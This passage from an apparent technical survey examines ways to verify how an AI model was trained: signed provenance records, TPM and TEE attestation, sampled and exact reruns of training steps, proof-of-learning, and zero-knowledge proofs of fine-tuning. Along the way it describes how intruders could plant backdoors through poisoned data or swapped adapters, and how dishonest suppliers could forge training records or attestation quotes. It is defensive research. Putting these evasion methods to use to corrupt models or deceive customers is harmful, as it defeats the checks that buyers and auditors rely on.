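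Plain statements about origin are also scarce. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that, of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face, 29.6% named a base model in their metadata and 7.1% named a training dataset. For the 93% that did not name a training dataset, a verifier would have none in the metadata to compare with a signed record.

Users also have to check the signatures. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that suppliers sign models but that checking the signature on download is still manual. Many companies run their services on Kubernetes, and an add-on for it can check signatures automatically, but operators have to install the add-on and label the services it should cover.

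### A training platform that writes the records

Suppliers have less opportunity to falsify a record if somebody else writes it. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a training platform built on this principle. The supplier uploads a dataset, a starting model and the training settings. The platform then trains the model and writes the record, acting as a neutral observer between the supplier and the customer.

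A worker program on the platform downloads the inputs and trains the model in an isolated container. It then hashes the inputs, the finished model, the logs and the test results, and signs an in-toto record of these hashes. Finally, it writes and signs a CycloneDX bill of materials that points to the record. Anyone with the platform's public key can check the signatures and upload a file to see whether its hash is in the record.

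The platform caught unauthorised changes to every type of file it stores, as expected of hashes. Making the record took about 0.4 seconds however long the training lasted. That is less than 0.2% of the total for a 231-second run of 100 passes over the data, and about 3% for a run of five passes. These tests used small models on one computer with a consumer graphics card. Larger files take longer to hash, and *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that the largest models exceed a terabyte and need a new hash and signature after every transformation. It proposes hashing on the GPU and rehashing only the parts that have changed.

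Suppliers can run only workflows that the platform's operators have approved, because their own code could falsify the record or change the files before the worker hashes them. So far these workflows cover classification and regression on tables and images with TensorFlow, which means the platform could not carry out our example order, which involves fine-tuning a language model with LoRA. The platform also records only the training stage and cannot yet link the bills of materials of successive stages into a chain. Vandendriessche and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept and a reference architecture.

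Some attacks would still succeed. A dataset with poisoned examples passes if it has the right format, because the platform does not check the quality or intent of the data. An intruder who breaks out of the container can interfere with training, and one who steals the signing key can forge records for any model. The platform uses a single key pair for all its customers, so one theft would cast doubt on every record. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest separate keys for each customer, stored in special hardware.

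### When the signer is compromised

Cesarano and Monperrus object more generally that in-toto and SLSA only move the need for trust from the file to whoever signs the record. Suppose an intruder controls the supplier's training cluster and adds a few thousand poisoned examples in memory after the program has hashed the dataset. The cluster trains on them, hashes the adapter and signs a record with the usual key. The model now has a backdoor, but its record has the right stages and hashes and a valid signature.

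Something similar happened with ordinary software in early 2026, when attackers used a compromised dependency to get into the automated build pipeline of LiteLLM, a software library, and published a release that stole passwords and keys. Cesarano and Monperrus cite the attack as a case where the signatures were valid because the legitimate build system had produced the release.

With conventional software, an outsider can often expose such an attack by rebuilding the program on a clean machine and comparing hashes. Training runs do not repeat exactly, so outsiders cannot check a model this way, and nobody can reconstruct a lost or false training record.

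This objection is strongest when one company controls the data, the cluster and the keys. It is weaker when different organisations sign neighbouring stages, because a falsified file then has to match a hash that another organisation recorded. Even then, only one party sees what happens during fine-tuning, and having another organisation sign the evaluation doesn't change that.

Cesarano and Monperrus therefore propose that the verifier rerun the stages that can give the same output every time, such as preprocessing and file conversion, and compare hashes. This doesn't require trusting a signature, so only training depends on attestation. In our example, someone with the raw data can rerun the filter, and someone with the trained adapter and the base model can rerun the conversion. Signed records are then needed only for fine-tuning and safety training.

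### Rerunning the conversion stage

This remedy requires the supplier to disclose everything that affects the output, and few do. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined quantisation, a conversion that stores each weight in fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller computer. They looked at the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a common format for such models. Of the 198 that contained a suitable file, none recorded the environment in which its maker had built the conversion program, though 19 model cards named the program's release.

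The environment matters because of rounding. When a program computes a · b + c, some processors round once, after both operations, and others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. The tiny difference can lead the conversion program to choose a different scale for a block of weights, which changes the stored numbers. On one machine with one build of the program, the output was identical in all ten runs. Three of the four formats that Liu and Tsai tested gave different files on an Apple computer and a Linux computer with a different type of processor. Turning off the combined rounding when building the program made the files from the two computers match in all four formats, with no measurable loss of quality.

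Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight published files from four repositories. With only the information on the model cards, they reproduced one. After adding the rounding setting and the exact number format for each weight matrix, they reproduced the weights in seven bit for bit on a standard PC processor. They could not reproduce the eighth, which came from an older release whose output also depends on the processor's instruction set.

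Some of these files also depend on calibration data, which are statistics collected by running the model on sample text to find which weights matter most. Liu and Tsai recomputed these statistics for one model from the same text, and none of the 186 entries matched exactly. A verifier therefore needs the original calibration file, and the signed record should include its hash. For our order, the customer could add the conversion program's release, its build settings and the number formats to the manifest. Cesarano and Monperrus's remedy would then work for the conversion stage with little extra work.

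A signature on the converted file cannot replace this check, because the company that converts a model is usually not the one that trained it, and it can sign a doctored conversion as easily as a faithful one.

### Records signed by a security chip

For the training stages themselves, hardware can take over part of the signer's role. Most servers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip with its own signing key. When the machine starts, each piece of software hashes the next one before running it and sends the hash to the chip. The chip does not store these hashes one by one. It updates a register according to

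R(new) = H(R(old) ‖ m)

where H is the hash function, R is the register's value and m is the hash of the next piece of software. No command sets the register to a chosen value, so its final value depends on everything loaded since the start and on the order of loading. The chip can sign this value together with a number that the verifier has just sent. The result is called a quote, and the fresh number shows that it is not an old one.

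Aguirre and Millet (2024) applied this to fine-tuning in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*. Their system, AICert, was developed by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, and the security company Mithril Security. AICert measures the machine's software at startup, then ties the training procedure, the data and the final weights to these measurements. The customer receives a bill of materials backed by the chip's signature, and can compare the listed data hash with the hash of the data the supplier declared.

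Aguirre and Millet call the result "irrefutable proof" of where a model came from, which is too strong given the limits they list. AICert works only for fine-tuning on Microsoft's Azure cloud with publicly available online data. No outside party had audited it, and nobody had tested its robustness. They also write that a verifier can confirm that the fine-tuning introduced no backdoor, but they leave detecting poisoned data and models to future work.

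AICert also requires the customer to trust the cloud provider, because it relies on a virtual TPM that the provider runs in software. A TPM measures programs when they load but does not protect the memory in which they run. An intruder who gains control of the machine after the measurement may be able to change the weights during training without altering the register.

### Trusted execution environments and confidential GPUs

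A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects the running program too. The processor encrypts the program's memory and keeps other software out, including the host's operating system. It can also sign a quote containing the hash of the code it loaded into the protected area. The processor's maker certifies the signing key, so the verifier does not have to rely on a key the supplier created.

Quotes have a small free field that the protected program can fill. For our order, the training program could fill it with a hash of five values: the manifest hash, the Merkle root of the dataset, the seed issued by the customer, the hash of the starting weights and the hash of the finished adapter. The customer compares the code hash in the quote with the hash of an approved training program, then checks the five values.

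Under these conditions, skipping work becomes much harder. A supplier that wants to run 1,500 steps has to change either the program, which changes the code hash, or the settings, which changes the manifest hash. An ordinary in-toto record would pass in both cases if the supplier lied. The seed also ties the quote to this order, so the supplier can't reuse a quote from an earlier job.

But the quote's meaning depends on the code, so somebody has to read the training program and confirm that it follows the manifest, counts the steps and writes the correct hashes into the free field. If a bug makes the program skip every tenth batch, the quote will still be valid even though the training is incomplete. The quote also doesn't show whether the data are good.

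Most training computation happens on GPUs, outside the main processor. Recent data-centre GPUs from NVIDIA have a confidential mode in which the GPU signs its own quote and exchanges only encrypted data with the protected part of the processor. The verifier has to check both the processor's quote and the GPU's, and confirm that they come from the same session. Otherwise a supplier could combine a genuine quote from one GPU with training done on another. Encryption takes time, so the slowdown depends on how much data moves. A fine-tuning run that fits on one GPU and receives small batches of text should slow down only slightly, but a run spread over many GPUs exchanges far more data.

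Two research systems show how TEEs could cover a model's whole history. According to Vandendriessche and colleagues, Atlas uses Intel's TDX, a TEE that protects an entire virtual machine, and records training and inference steps in a log that nobody can rewrite. Laminator issues "property cards", which are like model cards except that a TEE signs each claim. A card can cover how the supplier trained the model, its statistical properties and how it produced particular outputs. For example, if a protected program runs the evaluation, the card can tie the score to the exact model and test set, though the customer still has to decide whether the test was a good one.

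Vandendriessche and colleagues criticise both systems for using their own formats instead of CycloneDX or SPDX, and for depending on special hardware. They built AIBoMGen without a TEE to avoid the cost and extra setup. They also mention that researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from TEEs by observing side effects such as timing. They still want to add TEEs later, so that suppliers can run their own training scripts inside the protected area instead of having to use the approved workflows.

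### Suppliers who own the machine

TEEs were originally meant to protect a program from other software on the same computer. Since 2025, researchers have published attacks in which they opened servers and placed inexpensive devices between the processor and its memory to observe or manipulate the encrypted data passing between them. Some of these attacks recovered the keys that sign quotes. Processor makers generally don't promise protection against such physical attacks.

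This changes little for a cloud customer worried about hackers or other tenants, because those attackers can't reach the memory modules. But a supplier that trains on its own servers can open them whenever it likes. If it recovers a signing key, it can produce a valid quote for the approved program without running that program, and the customer can't tell the forged quote from a real one. Hardware records are therefore weakest against a dishonest supplier with its own data centre, which is the case where the customer needs them most.

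The customer can reduce this risk by requiring the supplier to train on machines that belong to someone else, such as a large cloud company with no interest in the outcome. The supplier would then need an accomplice inside that company. The cloud company would also have to confirm that the machine is one of its own, since an ordinary attestation quote does not show who has physical control of the processor.

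## Re-running a sample of the training steps

A verifier who doesn't want to rely on the supplier's signature or hardware can repeat part of the training. The supplier saves checkpoints during the run and keeps the batches. The verifier loads a checkpoint, computes the next few optimiser steps on the same batches, and compares the result with the supplier's record. Rerunning a tenth of the steps takes roughly a tenth of the original computation.

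### The basic check

Suppose the supplier in our example saves a checkpoint every five steps, or 625 in all. LoRA makes these checkpoints small enough to store. In a typical model with 7 billion weights, rank-8 adapters on the attention layers contain about 8.4 million numbers. A checkpoint that includes both of AdamW's running averages takes up about 100 megabytes, and all 625 take up 63 gigabytes. If the supplier trained the full weights, a single checkpoint would take up 84 gigabytes.

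When training ends, the supplier seals the record by publishing a hash that covers every step and checkpoint. Only then does the verifier draw steps at random, because a supplier that knew the draw in advance could compute those steps honestly and invent the rest. To check step 1,003, the verifier loads checkpoint 1,000 and computes steps 1,001 to 1,003. With a checkpoint every g steps, the rerun for step i starts from step

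κ(i) = g · ⌊(i − 1)/g⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down.

Xia and colleagues tried this on a model with 7 billion weights, which they fine-tuned for 100 steps. They planted a false loss at step 19, a false figure for the size of the weight change at step 35, and a skipped update at step 51. Their verification program drew ten steps at random and accepted the first seven. It then rejected step 35, where the recorded weight change was zero but the rerun produced a change of about 0.085. The check had taken 145 seconds by then, compared with 363 seconds for the training. Separate checks aimed at steps 19 and 51 caught the other two faults.

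Replaying one step took about 3.6 seconds. At that speed, a verifier could rerun 10% of the steps in our order in about 20 minutes, though larger batches or longer examples would take more time.

### How many steps to check

If k steps are faulty and the verifier checks each step with probability p, the chance of checking at least one faulty step is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The table applies this to the 3,125 steps in the order.

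| Fault | Faulty steps | Chance of detection, checking 1% | Chance of detection, checking 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps the adapter once | 1 | 1% | 10% |
| Someone packs poisoned examples into four batches | 4 | 4% | 34% |
| The supplier alters 1% of the steps | 31 | 27% | 96% |
| Someone raises the learning rate for 50 steps | 50 | 39% | 99.5% |
| The supplier skips more than half of the run | 1,625 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

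A supplier that cheats to save money has to do so in many steps, because skipping one saves only 1/3,125 of the computation. If a supplier ran only 1,500 of the 3,125 steps and invented the rest, ten random checks would be enough to expose it, because the chance that all ten land on real steps is 0.48^10, or less than 0.1%. Using smaller batches or a cheaper base model also affects most of the run, so a small sample is enough to detect those changes too.

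Sabotage can be much more concentrated. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) notes that a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor. An intruder could also train a doctored adapter elsewhere and insert it between two steps. Every later step would then be correct, so a 10% sample would miss the swap nine times out of ten.

However, such a swap usually moves the weights much further than normal training does. Measuring the distance between neighbouring checkpoints takes little computation, so the verifier can do it for the whole run and rerun any stretch where the distance is unusually large. An intruder could hide the jump by spreading it over many steps, but random sampling would then probably find one of those steps. Small changes in a few steps are the faults most likely to escape both checks.

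The figures in the table assume that the verifier samples single steps. Sampling whole blocks of five steps between checkpoints avoids extra computation but is less likely to catch faults that occur together. For example, 31 faulty steps in a row fall into only seven blocks, so checking 10% of the blocks has a 52% chance of finding a fault, compared with 96% for single steps. The supplier could avoid this problem by saving a checkpoint at every step, which would take about 315 gigabytes. The verifier can rerun all of a short stage. A safety-training stage of 200 steps, for instance, would need fewer reruns than a 10% sample of the fine-tuning.

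Xia and colleagues also tried sampling suspicious steps more heavily. Their program ranks the steps by how unusual the reported loss and weight change are. It draws about 80% of the sample from the top 15% of the ranking and the rest from all remaining steps. In three runs, each with five steps at four times the agreed learning rate, the top 15% contained 9 of the 15 faulty steps. When the fault was a skipped update, the top 15% contained only 1 of 15.

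They then compared sample sizes that gave at least a 90% chance of drawing a faulty step. On a model with 1.5 billion weights, the ranking reduced the verifier's time by 49% for five steps with the wrong learning rate and by 67% for ten. For five skipped updates, it increased the time by 38%. Calculating these sample sizes requires knowing where the faults are, which a real verifier wouldn't know. The supplier also writes the figures used for the ranking and can make them look normal, so part of the sample must still be chosen at random.

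### Why honest reruns differ

Comparing results is difficult because even an honest rerun often gives different numbers. Computers round after each addition, so the result depends on the order of the additions. For example, in FP16, a 16-bit number format, adding 65,504 and −65,504 gives 0, and adding 1 to that gives 1. But if the program first adds 1 to −65,504, the result rounds back to −65,504 because the format can't represent −65,503. Adding 65,504 then gives 0.

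*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two NVIDIA GPU models multiply the same short lists of numbers. The L40S returns 0 and the A100 returns 0.0020. Differences like this can grow over thousands of training steps.

GPUs divide long sums among many parallel threads, in a way that depends partly on the kernel, the small program that performs an operation such as a matrix multiplication. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab found that language models can give different answers to the same prompt because kernels add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. Its replacement kernels gave identical answers in 1,000 runs of a model with 8 billion weights, but reduced throughput by about 61.5%.

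The type of GPU also matters. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained the same models on three types of NVIDIA GPU, with the same software version, random seed and deterministic settings, in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*. Runs on the same type of GPU repeated exactly, but different types produced different weights.

Using a different card of the same GPU model doesn't seem to change the results. In tests of AI models answering prompts, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found identical results on different cards when the GPU model, software, number format and division of work stayed the same. Some AI models that store their weights as integers were exceptions.

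Besides rounding, software bugs and hardware glitches can cause an innocent mismatch. *OpGuard*, by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, describes how they can silently corrupt large training runs. The verifier should therefore repeat a failed check on another machine before accusing the supplier.

### What a tolerance lets through

When exact agreement isn't possible, the verifier has to accept small differences. If W is the supplier's checkpoint and W′ is the recomputed one, the check passes when

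d(W, W′) < δ

where d is a measure of distance and δ is the tolerance. If δ is too small, honest suppliers fail. If it is too large, a dishonest supplier can make changes that look like rounding error.

Such changes can add up. Suppose the tolerance for each of the 625 stretches between checkpoints is one unit of distance. Ordinary rounding errors point in different directions and partly cancel, so they probably total around √625 = 25 units, if training does not magnify them. A supplier that moves the weights by almost one unit in the same direction each time can shift them by nearly 625 units and still pass every check. Xia and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring exact agreement.

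### Proof-of-learning and the attacks on it

In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to check a record of training. They wanted to help the owner of a stolen model prove that they trained it, and to let a company check work it had distributed to outside computers. The trainer keeps regular checkpoints, a list of the examples in each batch, signatures of the data, and the settings. The verifier reruns selected stretches and checks that the resulting weights match the recorded ones within a set tolerance. To save time, Jia and colleagues suggested checking only the largest weight changes in each pass over the data, because they expected false records to contain unusually large jumps.

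They argued that faking a record would take at least as much computation as honest training. They showed this for attempts to run training backwards from the finished model and tested several other strategies, but had no general proof.

*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) soon reported forgeries that take less computation. The forger starts from the finished weights and invents a series of checkpoints leading to them. The forger then slightly alters the training examples until a rerun from one checkpoint reaches the next within the tolerance. If neighbouring checkpoints are already closer together than the tolerance, the altered examples barely need to change the weights.

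In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), Fang, Jia and colleagues, who included several of the scheme's inventors, could not get one of these attacks to work. They found that a verifier could block another by choosing a shorter distance between checkpoints. But they also developed their own attacks, which worked under many settings and took a fraction of the computation of the earlier ones.

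Their attacks exploited two weaknesses. A fixed tolerance was too loose at some points in training, so false steps could pass. The verifier also checked only the largest changes, so a forger could make sure that these were valid and that the invalid ones went unchecked.

These forgeries matter for outsourced training as well as for stolen models. A supplier that has trained on forbidden data could try to forge a training record that contains only permitted data and ends in the same weights.

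Fang and colleagues suggested making the tolerance depend on the size of each weight change. In the version they tested, the difference between the claimed and recomputed changes had to be smaller than either change, so invented steps could no longer pass just by being tiny. This stopped all the attacks known at the time, but Fang and colleagues could not prove that it would stop others. They concluded that a provably secure scheme of this kind would require a better theoretical understanding of deep learning. In particular, nobody knows whether having the finished weights makes it easier to construct a valid training history.

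Later designs therefore give the supplier less freedom. They fix the data and their order before training, choose the checks at random after the supplier has sealed the record, or remove the tolerance.

### Training-data transcripts

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) combines some of these changes with a test that does not require retraining. The supplier hands over a transcript containing the training data, code, settings and checkpoints. The supplier calculates a seed from the data and a number it chooses, and this seed determines the initial weights and the order of the examples. Changing one example changes the whole order, so the supplier can't easily fit a different dataset to an existing run. It can still try several seeds unless the customer issues the seed.

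The test relies on a model's tendency to do unusually well on examples it has just seen. For an example d and weights W, Choi and colleagues define memorisation as

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out examples − loss on d

The verifier compares M before and after the training segment that supposedly contained d. If the supplier used d, M should rise noticeably. The verifier only has to run the model on a small sample of examples, which takes much less compute than training. With 1% of the data, the new tests use about 1.3% as much compute as the original training.

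To look for omitted data, the verifier first finds the rise in M below which 10% of held-out examples fall. Few examples that the supplier used should fall below this value. If the supplier secretly left out half of a segment, about 10% of the omitted half and almost none of the other half would fall below it, or about 5% of the whole segment. Dividing 5% by 10% gives 0.5, an estimate of the omitted share.

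Choi and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, which they trained for 18,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They left out 5%, 50% or 95% of the data in a segment, and the test consistently distinguished even the 5% omission from honest training. The estimate is an upper limit, so a high value justifies rerunning the segment but doesn't prove that data are missing.

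Secretly added data are harder to find, because the verifier can't test examples it doesn't have. Choi and colleagues added either 50% more text from the same source or 5% more from a different source, the code-hosting site GitHub, to one segment. The memorisation test did not detect the added data. In both cases, however, the weights moved unusually far during that segment, and rerunning it on the declared data gave clearly different weights. A supplier could hide the unusual movement by also leaving out some declared data, and the verifier would then need the memorisation test to detect the omission.

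Choi and colleagues accept that their method can miss small additions in a few segments, including additions that plant backdoors. It also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own data during training. Suppliers often use reinforcement learning for safety training. The memorisation effect was weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate was low. Choi and colleagues trained full models on billions of tokens, so someone would have to test the method on LoRA fine-tuning before using it for an order like ours.

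### Optimistic verification and the search by halves

Sampling has a real chance of missing a single bad step. A complete rerun would catch it, but the customer may not be able to afford one for every order. The customer can instead use optimistic verification, which means accepting the model unless someone challenges it. If the customer becomes suspicious, an auditor repeats the whole run and compares the final hash with the supplier's.

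If the hashes differ, the auditor still has to show who is wrong. Srivastava and colleagues use a method from blockchain research that finds the first step on which the two sides disagree. Both sides have hashed their checkpoints and agree on the starting weights. They compare hashes from halfway through the run. If these match, the first difference lies in the second half; otherwise it lies in the first. They repeat the comparison within that half, and keep halving until they reach a single step.

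Suppose the supplier altered step 1,000. The hashes differ at step 1,562, match at 781, differ at 1,171, match at 976, and so on. After 12 comparisons, the two sides know they agree at step 999 and disagree at step 1,000. Twelve comparisons are enough for any run of 3,125 steps, because 2¹² is 4,096. A judge then loads the checkpoint from step 999, computes one step, and sees whose result is right. If the supplier refuses to provide a hash in time, it loses the dispute.

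The search works because a change at one step normally affects all later weights. For the same reason, a rounding difference at step 3 would make all the later hashes differ and lead the judge to a step that both sides computed honestly. The supplier and auditor therefore have to produce exactly the same numbers.

### Matching results across types of GPU

Srivastava and colleagues made this possible by training in a more precise number format than the customer needs and rounding after each layer of the model. For example, both sides calculate in 64 bits and round to 32. Rounding usually removes small differences, but they can survive when a value lies close to the boundary between two rounded numbers. If one GPU gets 2.4999 and the other gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3.

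The supplier therefore records which way it rounded values near a boundary, and the auditor follows the record when its own value is near the same boundary. Each entry is "down", "up" or "ignore", and five entries fit into one byte.

The method gave identical weights on all three types of GPU for ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, and for a version of GPT-2 with 117 million. Training took the supplier 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the audit took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. After compression, the rounding records took up 91 to 96 megabytes per step for ResNet-50 and 18 to 20 megabytes for GPT-2. At the GPT-2 rate, a run of 3,125 steps would need about 60 gigabytes, and a model with 7 billion weights would need far more because its layers produce more values. The auditor used only about 20 to 25 entries per step, a tiny fraction of the records, but the supplier could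 not predict which ones it would need.

A dishonest supplier could falsify the rounding directions. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the supplier still could not plant a backdoor of its choice, because it could only select among models trained on the agreed data with slightly different rounding. They leave a full analysis of this risk to future work.

### Larger models

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) applies the search when a customer gives the same job to two or more suppliers. If the results differ, a referee finds the first step on which the suppliers disagree, and then the first operation within that step, such as one matrix multiplication. The referee only has to compute that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The customer gets the right result if at least one supplier is honest, but pays for the training at least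 twice.

Hashing the complete state of a model with 8 billion weights takes about 15 seconds, so the suppliers in *Verde* don't do it after every step. They save only a few checkpoints at first, then rerun the disputed stretch with more closely spaced ones. With 20 checkpoints per round, they repeat less than 6% of the training, and three rounds are enough for 3,125 steps. LoRA reduces the hashing time because only the adapters and their running averages change.

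Arun and colleagues wrote RepOps, a library that always performs additions in the same order, to get identical results on different GPUs. On an NVIDIA A100, training a 1-billion-weight model took 67% longer than with standard software, and LoRA fine-tuning of an 8-billion-weight model took 126% longer. This version supported only 32-bit numbers and one GPU per run.

Donaghy and colleagues, from the same company, Gensyn, extended the approach to many GPUs. They trained a model with 1.61 billion weights on 400 billion tokens, using 48 GPUs for about a month. They published the data, the code, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Anyone can replay a step on a single NVIDIA GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor and get exactly the same result. Volunteers can each check a few steps, and together they may eventually cover the run.

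This required more than a fixed order of addition. Different types of hardware produce different random numbers from the same seed, for example, so the library computes each number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence. Apple GPUs also treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, so the library does the same on all other hardware. Training with the library was about five times slower than with well-optimised standard software.

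If the verifier can use the same type of GPU and the same software as the supplier, exact replay adds much less overhead. Xia and colleagues reproduced all 2,100 steps they tested on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. On the 7-billion-weight model, their recording system made training 13.4% slower for short examples and 49.9% slower for the longest ones.

The supplier may eventually be able to use its normal software. Badash and colleagues worked out how three generations of NVIDIA GPUs round and add during matrix multiplication, and wrote a program that reproduces the results exactly on an ordinary processor. The verifier only needs to know which GPU the supplier used. So far the program reproduces individual matrix multiplications, which are the main part of a training step but not all of it.

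*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) goes back to using a tolerance, but sets a separate one for each operation by measuring how much honest results vary between GPUs. It uses these tolerances to search for the disputed operation. If a theoretical limit on rounding error does not settle the dispute, a small committee recomputes the operation and votes. For language models, the measured tolerances were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the theoretical limits. None of the attacks designed for the paper got past the measured tolerances, whereas up to 2.4% succeeded against the theoretical limits alone on a model with 8 billion weights. The tests covered models producing answers, not training runs, in which small permitted errors could build up over thousands of steps.

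| System | Largest model tested | Hardware that can check it | Extra time for the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | 117 million weights, fine-tuning | Three types of NVIDIA GPU | 20–40% |
| Arun and colleagues | 8 billion weights, LoRA | Different NVIDIA GPUs | 126% |
| Yao and colleagues | 8 billion weights, answers only | Different NVIDIA GPUs | 0.3% |
| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.61 billion weights, full training | NVIDIA and Apple GPUs, ordinary processors | About 400% |
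| Xia and colleagues | 14 billion weights, LoRA | The same type of GPU | 13–50%, measured at 7 billion |

Exact reruns are therefore already practical for an order like the one in our example, as long as the supplier sets up the training run to be repeatable from the start. The customer should specify the GPU type, software versions and deterministic settings in the manifest, because the verifier can't add them afterwards.

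### What the auditor has to see

To rerun a step, the auditor needs the base model, the complete checkpoint, the batches, the training code and all the settings. Srivastava and colleagues' method also requires the rounding records. Rerunning a sample of steps reveals fewer batches to the auditor than a complete rerun, which requires the whole dataset, but a checkpoint from near the end of the run is almost the finished model.

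Suppliers have good reasons to object. The data may contain personal information or have a licence that forbids sharing, the weights may be what the supplier sells, and the code and settings may reveal methods that competitors could copy. If a company offers fine-tuning only on its own closed model, as OpenAI does, only auditors it trusts with the weights can use Srivastava and colleagues' method.

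In our example, the supplier has less to reveal, because the training data are the customer's own support logs and a public dataset, and the customer will receive the adapter anyway. If the base model is also public, the supplier mainly has to reveal its code and any settings not already in the manifest. A marketplace that checks models for many buyers has a harder task, because it would have to hold confidential data from competing suppliers.

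Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on a computer cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The auditor would keep only hashes of the data and weights, and the supplier would load the full files onto the cluster for each check. This limits what the auditor can take away, but somebody has to pay for the cluster and make sure its hardware can reproduce the original run.

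## Proving every training step without showing the data

Anyone who reruns training steps has to see the data and the weights, and some suppliers can't or won't show them to anybody. Such a supplier can instead give the customer a zero-knowledge proof that it carried out the steps correctly. The customer can check the proof in moments, but the supplier needs a great deal of extra computation to produce it.

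These proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Suppose the supplier claims that C = A · B, where all three are 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. Recomputing the product takes about 69 billion multiplications. The verifier can instead choose a random vector r and compare A · (B · r) with C · r, which takes about 50 million. If C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ, as long as the supplier committed to C before learning r.

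Many proof systems for AI models use a related method, the sum-check protocol. They apply it to committed values, so the verifier never sees the matrices. The supplier can derive the random numbers from a hash of its commitments, so the verifier doesn't have to take part while the supplier produces the proof. For operations such as the exponentials in a language model's attention layers, the supplier shows that each input-output pair appears in a public table. Cryptographers call the equations and table checks in a proof its constraints.

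### From the commitment to a single proof

In Verifiable Fine-Tuning, a system by Akgül and colleagues, the supplier first registers the dataset, the manifest and the starting weights. It then draws the batches and produces a separate proof for each optimiser step.

A step proof covers the whole calculation for one batch. The supplier has to show that its program ran the model on the examples, computed the loss, worked backwards to the gradients of the LoRA matrices, and updated them by the AdamW rule:

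m(t+1) = β₁ · m(t) + (1 − β₁) · g(t)

v(t+1) = β₂ · v(t) + (1 − β₂) · g(t)²

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η(t) · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε) − η(t) · λ · θ(t)

Here θ stands only for the numbers in the LoRA matrices A and B, and m and v are the running averages of the gradient and its square. The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, ε prevents division by zero, and λ is the weight decay. The manifest fixes β₁, β₂, ε, λ and the learning rate η for each step. The frozen weights must match the published hash of the base model.

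If a weight is 0.0100, the learning rate is 0.0002 and m̂ / (√v̂ + ε) is 0.5, the rule lowers the weight by 0.0001. Weight decay hardly changes the result, so the new value must be 0.0099. The proof has to establish that every trainable weight was updated by this rule.

A step proof is about 220 kilobytes, so 3,125 of them would take up almost 700 megabytes. To reduce this, the supplier combines them. Its program checks two neighbouring step proofs, confirms that the second step starts from the state where the first ended, and produces a new proof that it has done so. It then combines the new proofs in the same way. After 12 rounds, one proof remains for all 3,125 steps.

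The customer checks only this final proof, against the registered hashes and the hash of the final weights.

This proof covers one training run, so the supplier in our example would need a second manifest and a second proof for the safety-training stage. The second proof would start from the final hash of the first. Akgül and colleagues describe a variant for preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, but they report no results for it.

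### Which check catches which fault

| What the supplier does | Why the proof fails |
|---|---|
| Leaves out step 1,000 | The state after step 999 is not the state from which step 1,001 starts |
| Stops after 1,500 steps | The manifest requires 3,125 |
| Raises the learning rate for 50 steps | The rate differs from the schedule in the manifest |
| Resets AdamW's running averages | They do not follow from the averages of the previous step |
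| Trains on an example from outside the dataset | The example has no valid Merkle path to the published root |
| Trains on an example with a forbidden licence | The licence code in its leaf is not on the manifest's list |
| Trains on 10,001 medical examples | The total over the pass exceeds the quota |

The supplier can't pass the third check by using a higher learning rate and declaring the permitted one, because the new weights would not satisfy the AdamW equations for the declared rate. The proof also covers every step, whereas sampled reruns can miss the steps that broke the policy.

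Experiments support only part of this table. Akgül and colleagues injected sudden rises in the learning rate and changes to β₂, and the proofs failed immediately. Their quota checks found no violations in honest runs. They argue that skipping a step also breaks the proof, but they don't report testing this.

### Proving time for the example order

Akgül and colleagues measured these costs on a server with up to four GPUs, with examples of 2,048 tokens and batches of 64:

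| | Rank 8 | Rank 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to prove one step | 16.8 seconds | 31.2 seconds |
| Peak memory | 23.6 GB | 37.9 GB |
| Rise in perplexity | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Proving time for 3,125 steps | 14.6 hours | 27.1 hours |

The last row is the time per step multiplied by 3,125. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so the proved models were slightly worse than models trained normally. On a second dataset, in English and Chinese, perplexity rose by 2.5% and 3.0%. The final proof was about 4.1 megabytes, and a laptop checked it in 181 milliseconds.

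Steps with longer examples take much longer to prove. At 4,096 tokens, one step took 40 seconds, so the whole order would take almost 35 hours. The supplier can shorten the wait by proving different steps on different servers, because each proof needs only the data and states of its own step. Combining the proofs adds little time, as combining 10,000 of them took 8.7 minutes on four GPUs.

A supplier could also prove only some of the steps. Akgül and colleagues simulated 200 participants training a model together while an auditor checked a share of each participant's steps. Checking 5% of the steps over two rounds caught altered learning rates more than 95% of the time and forbidden examples more than 97% of the time. Checking 10% raised both figures above 99%.

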